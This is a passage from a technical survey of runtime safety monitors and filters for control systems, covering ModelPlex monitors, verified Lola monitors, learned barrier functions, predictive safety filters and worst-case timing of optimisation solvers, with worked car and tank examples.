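$$|\hat{y}^+ - \hat{y}| \le 2\Delta.$$

Quantifier elimination can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, and the formulas it produces can be long. Mitsch and Platzer's monitor for a simple water tank grew from 19 operators to 100 when they added sensor error. Their monitor for a robot that avoids moving obstacles had 10,980 operators and took about half an hour to generate. At ten processor cycles per operator, a 100 MHz chip would evaluate it in about 1.1 ms, which is still shorter than most control periods.

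#### Slow drift

A monitor that compares only consecutive readings can miss a slow drift. Mitsch and Platzer use the example of an approaching aircraft that is assumed to fly at a constant speed of 0.5, measured with an error of up to $\Delta = 0.1$. If the readings are 0.45, 0.58 and 0.70, the monitor accepts both steps because neighbouring readings differ by less than 0.2. But the true speed was between 0.35 and 0.55 at the first reading and between 0.60 and 0.80 at the third, so it cannot have been constant. After $n$ steps, the true value may differ from the model's prediction by as much as $2\Delta(n+1)$.

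The improved monitor keeps one interval of possible true values. It moves the interval according to the model's prediction, then intersects it with the range around each new reading. In the example, the second reading narrows the interval to between 0.48 and 0.55. The third leaves it empty, so the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor stores only the two ends of the interval, however long it has been running.

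Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors in simulations with random actuator disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. In the water tank simulation with sensor error, 6 percent of accepted steps deviated from the model, and 7 percent of steps that fitted the model caused false alarms. If the controller meets the theorem's conditions, the missed deviations cannot have broken the invariant. Each false alarm, however, may trigger an unnecessary fallback.

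All of this assumes that the sensor meets its specification. A broken sensor that reports a steady, plausible but wrong value can pass every test, so Mitsch and Platzer leave faulty sensors to other software that compares readings from several sensors.

### Verified monitors for stream specifications

Many engineers specify monitors without a model of the plant. In the language Lola, a specification takes streams of sensor values, calculates new streams from them, and raises an alarm when a condition becomes true. One such specification raises an alarm if a drone's altitude is below 200 in three consecutive readings.

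*Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) describes a compiler that turns Lola specifications into Rust programs and adds annotations for an automatic verifier. The verifier proves that the program calculates what the specification requires, never misuses memory and always finishes its calculations. Lola defines its streams as unlimited sequences, but the program keeps only the last few values, so the compiler adds a record of all past values to the proof. The verifier shows that the program's memory always matches the latest part of this record, which lets the compiler leave the record out of the running program.

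The altitude monitor took 6.2 ns per reading on average, compared with 438 ns for an interpreter of the same specification. A larger monitor for a server's network traffic took 63.4 ns. Verification took a median of 225 seconds for the first monitor and about 15 minutes for the second. On a third specification, which detects a drone's flight phases, the verifier found possible divisions by zero. After Finkbeiner and colleagues rewrote it without division, four verification attempts succeeded, two did not finish within three hours, and four crashed or were inconclusive. These delays and failures occur offline, so they lengthen development but do not affect the deadline.

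RTLola, a real-time version of the language, rules out properties that no monitor can check with a fixed amount of memory. Schwenger gives an example in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020): every request must receive a response within a second. A monitor would have to store the time of every open request, and there is no limit to how many can be open at once. RTLola therefore offers approximations that need only constant memory, but these can miss violations. For example, a barometer that should send between 9 and 11 readings in any second might send 3, 7, 7 and 3 in four successive half-seconds. A monitor that counts once per second finds 10 each time and misses that the two middle half-seconds together contain 14.

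These proofs show that the monitor implements its specification, but not that the specification is enough for safety. For example, the drone may be unable to avoid the ground by the third low reading. Engineers could combine the two approaches by writing a ModelPlex formula as a Lola condition, since the formula uses only current and previous values. ModelPlex would then justify trusting the formula, and the Lola compiler would produce a verified program that evaluates it.

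### Learned controllers

Platzer describes work with Fulton that puts a ModelPlex monitor around a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error. When the plant leaves the states that the model describes well, the original safety proof no longer applies, and a method from their later work steers the plant back towards those states.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, proposes a Simplex architecture for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models. These models may help write specifications, but independent tools have to check the results. With ModelPlex, such a check would catch a wrong invariant, because the proof would fail, but not a wrong assumption about the brakes.

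Learned perception causes a more serious problem. The monitor for imprecise sensors assumes an error of at most $\Delta$, but a neural network that misses a pedestrian reports no obstacle at all. Zheng and colleagues want perception software to report each output's uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable, and to output "unknown" when those conditions fail. A gate could then respond to "unknown" by using the fallback. This works only if the network detects its own failures. The uncertainty estimates are also often statistical, in which case the monitor's guarantee would hold only with some probability.

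## Learned barrier and Lyapunov functions as fast filters

ModelPlex needs an invariant, which engineers can find by hand for a car on a straight road. For a quadrotor, or a car steering at the limit of its tyres, there may be no known formula that is suitable. Engineers can instead train a neural network to represent the safe set and prove offline that the network has the properties a safety proof requires. Online, the gate evaluates the network and its gradient at the current state and corrects the proposed action with a short formula.

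### The barrier condition

A barrier function $h(x)$ is zero or more on the safe set and negative at every accident state. The gate allows an action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that designers choose. Far inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. If the condition holds at every moment, then $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a plant that starts in the safe set stays there for all time.

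For the car, let $h = s - v^2/(2b)$, the distance that would remain after full braking. The distance $s$ shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $u$, so

$$\dot h = -v - \frac{vu}{b}, \qquad\text{and the condition becomes}\qquad u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 20 m/s and 42 m from the obstacle, $h$ is 2 m. With $b = 5$ m/s² and $\alpha = 1$/s, the filter demands braking of at least 4.5 m/s². The gate that checked recoverability one period ahead still let the car hold its speed at this point. The barrier filter intervenes earlier and more gradually, depending on $\alpha$:

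| $\alpha$ | Distance below which the car may not hold 20 m/s | Braking required at 42 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1/s | 60 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| 5/s | 44 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 10/s | 42 m | None |
| 20/s | 41 m | None, and the car may accelerate |

The distance $s$ alone would not work as a barrier function here. Its rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain the acceleration, so the gate could not influence it directly. Engineers can handle such functions with second derivatives.

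### The Lyapunov condition

A Lyapunov function $V(x)$ is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, and it satisfies $\dot V \le -\kappa V$ for some positive $\kappa$. Therefore $V(t) \le V(0)e^{-\kappa t}$, so the plant approaches the target. The ellipsoids for linear plants came from such functions.

A Lyapunov function proves more than a barrier function. If $V$ always falls, the plant can never leave the set where $V \le c$, so $h = c - V$ is a barrier function. But a filter that required every action to reduce $V$ would be much stricter than a barrier filter, and an untrusted controller is usually meant to do something other than return the plant to one state. A Lyapunov function is better suited to certifying the fallback.

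*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to state such conditions so that a program can check them. For a discrete-time plant, $V$ at the next state must be at most $(1-\kappa)V(x)$. The program can only check this over a box of states, and the set where $V$ is at most some level $\rho$ may extend outside that box, so the program must also prove that the next state is still in the box. If a disturbance can add up to $\nu$ to $V$ in each step, $V$ stays at or below $\rho$ as long as $\nu \le \kappa\rho$, because at the edge of the set, where $V = \rho$, the disturbance then adds no more than the controller removes.

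In continuous time, engineers usually exclude a small region around the target, where $V$ is close to zero and the condition is hard to verify. The proof then shows that the plant reaches this region in finite time and stays there.

### A filter in closed form

In many plants the action enters the equations of motion linearly, $\dot x = f(x) + G(x)u$. The barrier condition then has the form $a^Tu \ge c$, with

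$$a = G(x)^T\nabla h(x), \qquad c = -\alpha h(x) - \nabla h(x)^T f(x).$$

If $u_p$ is the proposed action, the closest action that satisfies the condition is

$$u^* = u_p + \max(0,\ c - a^Tu_p)\,\frac{a}{\|a\|^2}.$$

When the proposal satisfies the condition, the second term is zero and the gate changes nothing. Otherwise $c - a^Tu_p$ is the shortfall, and a step in the direction of $a$ removes it with the smallest possible change. For the car at 42 m, $a = -4$ and $c = 18$. If the controller proposes to hold speed, the shortfall is 18 and the formula gives $u^* = 18 \cdot (-4)/16 = -4.5$ m/s², as before.

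The gate needs one evaluation of the network, one gradient and a few products. A network with four inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons takes 4,416 multiplications, and its gradient takes about as many again. At ten processor cycles per multiplication, a 100 MHz chip would finish in about 0.9 ms. The amount of work is the same in every state, so engineers can bound the running time as they would for any network of fixed size. The program must treat $a = 0$ separately to avoid dividing by zero. The action then has no immediate effect on $h$, so either every action satisfies the condition or none does.

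The formula ignores actuator limits, and capping $u^*$ at those limits can break the condition. Suppose the outputs of two actuators must add up to at least 2 and both proposed values are zero. The formula sets each to 1. If the first actuator can deliver only 0.5, capping it leaves a total of 1.5, even though the second could have supplied the rest. The gate can instead increase the correction in steps, and each time an actuator reaches its limit, hold it there and continue with the others. This takes at most as many steps as there are actuators if the proposal was within the limits. Filters with many conditions generally need an optimisation solver.

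#### Measured running times

*Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation* (Kamaldar, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a trained network $h$ into C++ code for small processors. The code calculates with *dual numbers* $p + q\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon^2 = 0$. If the input is $x + \varepsilon f(x)$, the output is $h(x)$ plus $\varepsilon$ times the rate at which $h$ changes along $f$, so one pass gives both the value and the derivative. However many layers the network has, the pass needs at most four stored numbers per neuron of the widest layer, which is 1 KB for 64 neurons.

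The usual method, backpropagation, needs more memory as the network gets deeper, but was faster in three experiments on a microcontroller. Kamaldar also reports the longest time observed for a complete filter step, which is not a proved bound.

For linear plants, designers can build $h$ from any set that control can keep the plant's state inside. *Minkowski's functional* gives the factor by which the set must be scaled for its edge to pass through $x$, and $h(x)$ is one minus this factor. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tests such a filter on an electric motor drive, where the slowest evaluation took 28 µs of the 150 µs available.

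#### Smoothness near the boundary

Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier filters change the proposed action smoothly and no more than necessary. Jäger and colleagues object that small fluctuations in the state near the boundary can repeatedly switch the condition on and off, which wears out actuators.

For the car, the disagreement depends on $\alpha$ and the speed. An error of $\delta$ in the measured distance shifts the permitted acceleration by $b\alpha\delta/v$. With a 10 cm error at 20 m/s, the shift is 0.025 m/s² for $\alpha = 1$/s and 0.25 m/s² for $\alpha = 10$/s. At 1 m/s with $\alpha = 10$/s, it is 5 m/s², so noise alone could switch the brakes between full and off.

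### Training a network and proving it correct

Training starts from sampled states. The loss function penalises the network for giving positive values to unsafe states, giving negative values to safe ones, and violating the barrier condition. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) first train the network only to distinguish safe from unsafe states and add the barrier condition later. They penalise the network more strongly for the unsafe states with the highest values.

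A verifier then tries to prove that, throughout the region, $h$ is negative at every unsafe state and at least one permitted action satisfies the barrier condition wherever $h \ge 0$. If the verifier finds a state that violates either requirement, engineers add this counterexample to the training data and train again. They stop when the verifier has proved that both requirements hold. The loop may never end, because training is not guaranteed to produce a valid barrier function.

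Many earlier verifiers gave the exact conditions to an SMT solver, whose running time grows rapidly with the size of the network. Newer ones use *bound propagation*, which replaces each nonlinear operation with straight lines above and below it. Combining these lines layer by layer gives a linear function that never exceeds the true one and whose minimum over a box is easy to calculate. If that minimum is above zero, the box is verified. If not, the program splits the box and tries again, because straight lines fit better over a smaller range.

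The function $F(x) = \max(0,x) - 0.5x + 0.4$ has a minimum of 0.4 for $x$ between −1 and 1. If the program replaces $\max(0,x)$ with the lower line 0, it gets a lower bound of −0.1, which is too low to prove that $F$ is positive. If it then splits the range at zero, the lines are exact on both halves and the proof succeeds. A lower line with slope 0.5 would also give 0.4, without splitting. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe searches for better lines automatically. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU, and it also looks for counterexamples before and during the splitting. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

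The barrier condition also contains the network's gradient multiplied by the plant's equations of motion. Vertovec and colleagues extend bound propagation to gradients and bound each product with linear functions. Because the condition is linear in the action, the best permitted action lies at an extreme of the actuators' range, so the verifier does not have to search between them.

They tested the method on six plants, four with two state variables, one with three and one with four:

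| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | SMT solver dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | No result given |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | No result given |

The method proved the conditions over the whole region in all six cases, on a desktop computer with an old graphics card. Proofs for networks of the same size took from two seconds to 36 minutes, so the plant affects proof time at least as much as the network does. The largest network would also be slow to run, because computing its value alone takes about 66,000 multiplications. Computing both the value and the gradient would take about 13 ms on the 100 MHz chip.

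A learned function needs far less memory than a grid, but the proof still has to cover the whole region, and the number of boxes it must check can grow exponentially with the number of variables. These experiments use at most four variables, fewer than the six or so that grid methods can handle.

#### Making the proof part of the training

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate verification step. During training, the method passes whole sets of states through the network instead of individual states, and calculates a set guaranteed to contain all the outputs. The loss depends on the worst value in that set, so a loss of zero proves that the barrier certificate is valid. Training moves the boundary where the barrier function is zero, so the program has to enclose the boundary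 again in every iteration by splitting the state space. The method applies to a plant with a fixed controller, which makes it suitable for proving a fallback safe.

Li and colleagues describe a less radical version that uses the verifier's bounds as one part of the loss, then fully verifies the trained network. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, the resulting network took a fifth as long to verify as one trained only on counterexamples.

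### Sampling margins

The proof assumes that the barrier condition holds at every moment, but the gate checks it only once per control period and holds the action in between. Suppose $\alpha$ is 20/s and the period is 0.1 s. When the car is 41 m from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, $h$ is 1 m and the filter lets the car hold its speed, but the condition fails immediately after the check. One period later the car is 39 m away and needs 40 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s even under full braking.

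A smaller $\alpha$ helps. While the car holds its speed or brakes, $h$ shrinks by at most a fraction $\alpha T$ per period, so with $T = 0.1$ s it cannot become negative if $\alpha$ is at most 10/s. But this bound does not cover acceleration from rest. When $v = 0$, every acceleration satisfies the condition, so a car standing 1 cm from the obstacle may accelerate at 2 m/s². After one period it has reached the obstacle and is still moving.

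A general solution is to add a margin. Let $q = \dot h + \alpha h$, which has to stay at or above zero. If $q$ can fall by at most $L$ per second while the gate holds an action, then requiring $q \ge LT$ at each check keeps it from becoming negative before the next one. For the car at 20 m/s with $\alpha = 1$/s, $q$ falls at a rate of

$$\left(1 + \frac{u}{b}\right)(u + \alpha v),$$

which reaches about 31 m/s² under full acceleration. The margin for a period of 0.1 s is then 3.1 m/s. Full braking keeps $h$ constant, so below $h = 3.1$ m not even full braking passes the test.

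Most of this conservatism comes from using one margin for every action. If the gate calculates the margin for the action it is considering, the required braking at $h = 2$ m rises only from 4.5 to 4.54 m/s². But the condition is then quadratic in $u$, and the simple closed form no longer applies. For a neural network, designers also need a bound on how quickly its gradient changes.

Designers can avoid the margin by proving directly for the sampled plant that $h$ at the next state is at least $(1-\gamma)h(x)$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This condition is usually nonlinear in the action because the network evaluates $h$ at the next state. The gate can still accept or reject a proposal with one prediction and one network evaluation, but finding the closest safe alternative requires a search. The proof also has to rule out accidents between samples.

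### When no permitted action satisfies the condition

If the offline proof includes the actuator limits, every state in the safe set has at least one permitted action that satisfies the barrier condition. A margin added after the proof can rule out that action, as it did for the car below 3.1 m. Two barrier conditions can also conflict, even if each has been proved separately. If an obstacle ahead requires braking of at least 4.5 m/s² and a car close behind allows at most 3 m/s², no action satisfies both. Engineers therefore have to prove that the conditions can always be satisfied together, or provide a fallback with its own safe set.

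Another solution is to let the filter violate a condition slightly when it has to. It then always finds an action, but the action may not be safe. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports tests of such a filter for a vehicle on twelve layouts. With a condition for tyre grip, the learned barrier value for obstacles never fell below 0.29. Without that condition, the filter could request sideways accelerations that the tyres could not deliver, and the lowest value was −0.05. The vehicle had left the learned safe set, although the filter found a solution at every step. The filter used the permitted violation on 0.16 percent of steps with the tyre condition and 2.77 percent without it.

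In the same tests, removing the safety margin reduced the lowest barrier value from 0.29 to 0.20, and doubling $\alpha$ from 5 to 10 reduced it to 0.14.

### Certificates tested only on samples

Some engineers skip the verification and test the trained network on many states. As with timing tests, finding no violations in random states only limits how common violations can be. An untrusted controller may still drive the plant to one of the few states where the network is wrong.

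Samples can support a proof if engineers also have a bound on how quickly $q$ changes between states. If $q$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, no violation lies within a distance $q/K$ of a sample with value $q$. The samples must be close enough for these neighbourhoods to cover the region, so the number needed again grows exponentially with the number of variables. Near the boundary, $q$ may be almost zero, so the samples there must be especially dense.

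### Rounding errors in the deployed network

As with ModelPlex, the proof is usually about real numbers, while the code in the gate uses rounded arithmetic, and its library functions may also return slightly different values. Kamaldar calls the compiler's derivatives exact, meaning only that the method itself adds no approximation error. Automated tests check that the generated code's values and first derivatives match those from PyTorch, the software used for training, to within an absolute and relative tolerance of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. For the car at 42 m, errors of this size in $a$ and $c$ would change the required braking by about 0.0005 m/s².

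A small extra margin would cover such errors, but agreement on test inputs does not prove that the errors are always this small. Engineers would need a bound that holds for every state, for example from the interval arithmetic that VeriPhy uses. They also have to verify the network they deploy. The compiler does not certify the networks it translates, and Vertovec and colleagues verify networks but do not compile them for a small processor, so neither work alone provides a filter that is both proved and timed.

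Networks built from $\max(0,z)$ have a further complication, because this function has no derivative at zero. A verifier can allow for every slope between 0 and 1 there, so the proof covers whichever slope the code uses.

### Stochastic barrier certificates

If the disturbances have no useful upper limit but engineers know their probabilities, a stochastic certificate can bound the probability of ever leaving the safe set. It is a function $B(x)$ that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Whatever safe state $x$ the plant is in, the expected value of $B$ at the next state must be no greater than $B(x)$. Then

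$$P(\text{the plant ever reaches an unsafe state}) \le B(x_0),$$

where $x_0$ is the starting state. To see why, imagine stopping the process as soon as it becomes unsafe. The expected value of $B$ never rises above $B(x_0)$, and every run that became unsafe contributes at least 1 to it, so the share of such runs can be at most $B(x_0)$.

Suppose gusts of wind and a controller move a robot by one unit in each step, towards the edge of a platform with probability 0.4 and away from it with probability 0.6. At a distance of $k$ units, let $B = (2/3)^k$. The expected value at the next step is

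$$0.4\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{k-1} + 0.6\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{k+1} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k,$$

so the condition holds. From 10 units away, the robot has at most a 1.7 percent chance of ever reaching the edge, and from 30 units away about 1 in 190,000. A fixed risk in every step would eventually add up to near certainty, but here the robot tends to drift away from the danger. If both directions were equally likely, it would reach the edge sooner or later, and no certificate could give a bound below 1.

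For many plants the expected value of $B$ can rise slightly. If it rises by at most $\delta$ per step, the probability of an accident within $N$ steps is at most $B(x_0) + \delta N$. With ten decisions a second and $\delta$ equal to one in ten million, each hour adds 0.36 percentage points to this bound. Because the bound grows with time, the guarantee covers a limited period instead of the plant's whole life.

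A gate can admit only actions that keep the expected value of $B$ from rising. The bound then holds for any untrusted controller that cannot predict the disturbances, as long as some permitted action always passes. Vertovec and colleagues note that earlier work verified neural certificates of this kind with bound propagation. But at run time the gate has to average $B$ over all possible disturbances, which usually takes more than one network evaluation. If it estimates the average from random samples, the check may be wrong, and designers have to add that error to the bound.

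## Filters that solve an optimisation problem in every control period

A barrier filter relies on a large safe set that engineers have found and proved offline. They can avoid most of this work if the gate searches for a safe plan during operation. They then need only a small safe set offline, but the gate must solve an optimisation problem before every deadline, and the solving time can vary greatly between states.

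### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a *predictive safety filter*. In every control period, it looks for a sequence of $N$ actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and ends in a known safe set:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_p\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in X,\quad u_i \in U,\quad x_N \in S.$$

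Here $x_0$ is the measured state, $u_p$ is the proposed action, and $X$ and $U$ are the permitted states and actions. $S$ is the *terminal set*, in which a simple controller can keep the plant safe forever. The gate applies only $u_0$ and solves the problem again in the next period. If some safe plan starts with the proposed action, then $u_0 = u_p$ and the gate changes nothing.

For the car, the terminal set can be all states in which the car has stopped short of the obstacle. Suppose the car is 42 m away at 20 m/s, the period is 0.1 s and the controller proposes to hold speed. The filter finds a plan that holds speed for one period and then brakes fully for 40 periods, so it accepts the proposal. At 41 m, no safe plan starts by holding speed, and the safe plan closest to the proposal starts by braking at about 2.5 m/s².

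This plan needs 41 periods. If the filter could plan only 20 periods ahead, it would find no plan at any speed above 10 m/s, even on an empty road, because the car cannot stop from those speeds in two seconds. Designers can lengthen the plan, which makes the online problem larger, or enlarge the terminal set. With the terminal set $v^2 \le 2bs$, one period is enough.

A gate that simulates a fixed fallback accepts only states from which that fallback works. The predictive filter can choose any manoeuvre the model allows, so it can accept more states without storing a description of them.

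Wabersich and Zeilinger designed their filter for models learned from data, which may be inaccurate in states the plant has rarely visited. Their simplest version keeps the whole plan within the region where the model is accurate. The full version allows some uncertainty and tightens the limits to leave room for prediction errors. The real path then has a chosen probability of staying within a widening tube around the plan, and the safety guarantee holds with the same probability.

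If the model is wrong, the plant may reach a state from which no plan exists. The gate can continue with the rest of its previous plan, but that plan may no longer be safe. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem that penalises violations of the limits but allows them. This problem always has a solution, and applying it gradually returns the plant to states where the original filter works, though the plant may break a limit on the way.

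### Solving the problem for every state in advance

If the model and the limits are linear, the filter's problem is a *quadratic program*, which minimises a quadratic function subject to linear inequalities. Arnström and Axehill (2020), in *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming*, write such problems in the form

$$\min_z\ \tfrac{1}{2}z^THz + (f + F\theta)^Tz \quad\text{subject to}\quad Az \le b + W\theta.$$

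The vector $z$ contains the planned actions. The parameter $\theta$ contains the values that change from one period to the next. For a safety filter, these are the measured state and the proposed action. Engineers know all the other terms before the filter runs.

Bemporad, Morari and colleagues showed in 2002 how to solve this kind of problem offline for every $\theta$ at once. Control engineers call the method *explicit model predictive control*. Model predictive control is the general practice of making a new plan in every period. The explicit method uses the *active* constraints, those that hold with equality at the solution. Once these are known, the solution follows from linear equations in which $\theta$ appears only linearly, so the best action is a weighted sum of the entries of $\theta$ plus a constant.

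Take a tank whose level $x$ must stay between 0 and 10. In each period a pump can change the level by any amount $u$ between −1 and 1. Every permitted level is recoverable, because the pump can stop, so a plan of one period is enough. The filter has four constraints and five possible answers:

| Proposal | Active constraint | Action applied |
|---|---|---|
| Within all limits | None | $u_p$ |
| Fills too fast for the pump, with $x \le 9$ | $u \le 1$ | $1$ |
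| Would overfill the tank, with $x > 9$ | $x + u \le 10$ | $10 - x$ |
| Drains too fast for the pump, with $x \ge 1$ | $u \ge -1$ | $-1$ |
| Would overdrain the tank, with $x < 1$ | $x + u \ge 0$ | $-x$ |

The gate stores each of these five formulas with the region of states and proposals where it applies. At run time, it finds the right region and evaluates that region's formula. The number of regions is fixed, so the lookup time is easy to bound.

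The difficulty is the number of regions. A problem with $m$ constraints has $2^m$ combinations of active constraints, or about 1.05 million if $m = 20$, though many of them can't occur. The tank has 16 combinations but only five regions, because its single unknown can normally satisfy only one equation at a time.

Arnström and colleagues use a controller that balances a pendulum on a moving cart and has 20 constraints, an upper and a lower limit on each of ten planned actions. No action can be at both limits at once, which leaves $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sets. The parameter has eight entries, so each formula for the first action needs nine numbers. If every set occurred, the formulas would take up 2.1 MB, not counting the boundaries of the regions. The microcontroller in their experiments has 512 kB of flash memory.

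Explicit solutions are therefore most useful for small, fast plants. The motor-drive filter in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* uses an explicit solution.

### Predicting every step of an active-set solver

For larger problems, the gate has to run a solver online. An *active-set solver* starts from a guess at which constraints are active, meaning that they hold with equality at the optimum. It keeps these constraints in a list called the *working set* and solves the problem with them treated as equations. It then adds a constraint that the solution violates, or removes one that prevents a better solution, and repeats until no change is needed. In practice, the number of steps is usually far below the exponential worst case.

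Suppose the tank's level is 9.5, so it has room for only 0.5 more. The solver starts with an empty working set and adds the first violated constraint it finds, checking the pump's limits before the tank's. A proposal of 0.8 violates only the tank's limit, so the solver adds that limit and gets 0.5. If the proposal is 3, the solver first adds the pump's limit and gets 1. This would still overfill the tank, so it adds the tank's limit too. The two equations contradict each other, so the solver drops the pump's limit and gets 0.5. The second calculation therefore takes longer to reach the same answer.

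Arnström and Axehill's method computes all such sequences offline. It starts with the whole set of possible parameters and follows the solver step by step. Every intermediate result is a formula in $\theta$, so each branch in the solver depends on inequalities in $\theta$. The method splits the parameter set along these inequalities and follows each part separately until the solver would stop. All parameters in the same final part lead to the same sequence of working sets, and the longest sequence gives the exact worst-case number of steps.

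The method also covers problems with several equally good solutions. This is useful for a predictive safety filter, whose objective depends only on the first action and so may leave later actions undetermined.

### From steps to an exact execution time

In 2023, Arnström and colleagues turned these sequences into execution times. Two problems take the same time if they make the processor execute the same instructions and access the same memory addresses in the same order. Engineers can therefore run one problem from each part on the real hardware and record the longest time. The result is exact even though the parameters have infinitely many possible values.

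The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The solver always starts from the same known processor state, or engineers measure from a starting state at least as slow as any that can occur in operation.
- Nothing interrupts the solver while it is running.
- Within each step, the working set alone determines which instructions the processor executes and which memory addresses it accesses.

Arnström and colleagues had to adapt the solver's code to satisfy the last assumption. For example, they rewrote the search for the smallest number in a list so that the order of the values no longer affects which instructions run. They satisfied the assumption about the starting state by emptying the microcontroller's instruction cache before each run. Because the solver must not be interrupted, even an urgent task has to wait until it has finished.

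For the pendulum controller, the offline analysis took 14 seconds and produced 89,149 problems. This is more than the 59,049 possible sets of active constraints because different sequences can lead to the same answer. Running all the problems took about ten minutes. The slowest took 136,809 processor cycles, or 1.6 ms at 84 MHz. Arnström and colleagues then ran a million random problems, and each took exactly the predicted number of cycles. A commercial static analysis tool gave a bound of 5.7 million cycles for the same program, about 40 times the true worst case.

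Engineers can skip a problem if its sequence is only the beginning of a longer one, because the longer one cannot be faster. With this shortcut, the results for plans of different lengths were:

| Periods in the plan | Problems to run | Total offline time | Worst case online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 900 | 6 s | 0.6 ms |
| 8 | 8,236 | 1 min | 1.0 ms |
| 10 | 52,637 | 6 min | 1.6 ms |
| 12 | 261,341 | 34 min | 2.7 ms |
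| 14 | 1,020,459 | 2.7 h | 3.8 ms |

Lengthening the plan from 6 periods to 14 made the worst case less than seven times longer but multiplied the number of problems by more than 1,000. The offline analysis therefore becomes impractical well before the online solver becomes too slow. The analysis also assumes that $H$, $A$ and the other fixed terms do not change, so it no longer applies if the gate updates its model during operation, for instance because the car's load has changed.

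### A solver that always takes the same number of steps

Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, present a solver whose running time engineers can predict without analysing the particular problem. It is an *interior-point* method, which approaches the solution gradually through points that keep certain quantities strictly positive. In each step, the remaining error shrinks by exactly the factor

$$1 - \frac{0.414213}{\sqrt{n+1}}.$$

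The solver first scales the problem so that the error is at most $n+1$ at the start, and stops when the error is guaranteed to be at most $\varepsilon$. The number of steps is therefore

$$\left\lceil \frac{\log\left(\frac{n+1}{\varepsilon}\right)}{-\log\left(1 - \frac{0.414213}{\sqrt{n+1}}\right)} \right\rceil.$$

Wu and colleagues describe $n$ as the number of constraints. Their standard form requires every unknown to be non-negative, and these requirements count as constraints, so $n$ is the number of unknowns plus the number of other constraints. For $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the solver takes 438 steps, whatever the state or the model. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-8}$ raises this to 548.

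Each step solves one system of linear equations in a fixed number of operations, so the total is fixed too. The model can change in every period, which the active-set analysis does not allow. But the solver does as much work on easy problems as on hard ones. Wu and colleagues say that commonly used interior-point methods probably need fewer than 50 steps, but are not guaranteed to converge.

The pendulum problem shows how much extra computation this generality requires. It has $n = 20$, so the solver needs 178 steps for an accuracy of $10^{-6}$. Solving the equations takes about 6,000 operations per step, or 1.1 million in total. The active-set solver took 136,809 cycles on its slowest problem.

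Wu and colleagues tested their solver on a controller for a model of an F-16 aircraft with a control period of 50 ms, using a desktop computer with an Apple M4 chip:

| Periods in the plan | Solver time | Average constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 ms | 0 |
| 10 | 8.7 ms | 0 |
| 15 | 22.8 ms | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 47.6 ms | 0.0009 |
| 25 | 86.3 ms | 0.0103 |

The violations appeared even though $\varepsilon$ was $10^{-8}$. Longer plans make the equations more sensitive to small errors, and Wu and colleagues say that a smaller $\varepsilon$ can remove the violations but takes more time. They recommend a plan of 10 periods. A certified accuracy still leaves a small error, so the limits in a safety gate's optimisation problem should be slightly tighter than the real ones.

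In a second test, the solver ran a barrier filter for adaptive cruise control in 0.065 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 0.008 ms, while two solvers in MATLAB took 0.297 and 0.361 ms and varied much more. Wu and colleagues state that the solver's time is certified to be below 0.075 ms. That is only 1.25 standard deviations above the average, which leaves little room for slower runs. The proof covers only the number of operations, so a hard deadline would still require a timing analysis of the processor.

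The solver can also detect when a problem has no solution, in which case the gate has to use its fallback. It detected every infeasible problem in sets of 100 random ones, while two widely used solvers missed some.

*A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with O(n^3) Time Complexity* (Wu and Braatz, 2025) presents a solver whose total work grows with the cube of the problem's size instead of with the power 3.5. This is the same growth rate as for solving a single system of linear equations. The solver achieves it by updating an earlier solution of the linear equations instead of solving them again in every step. In the aircraft example, the solver took 11 ms of the 50 ms period.

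However, this faster solver accepts only upper and lower bounds on the unknowns. Wu and Braatz replace other constraints with penalties, so the solver's answer may violate a safety limit if the penalty is too small or the limits conflict. In their aircraft test, the angle of attack started outside its safe range, and a large penalty made the controller bring it back into range before doing anything else. A gate that used this solver would have to check separately whether the answer satisfies the limits.

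### When an unfinished answer is good enough

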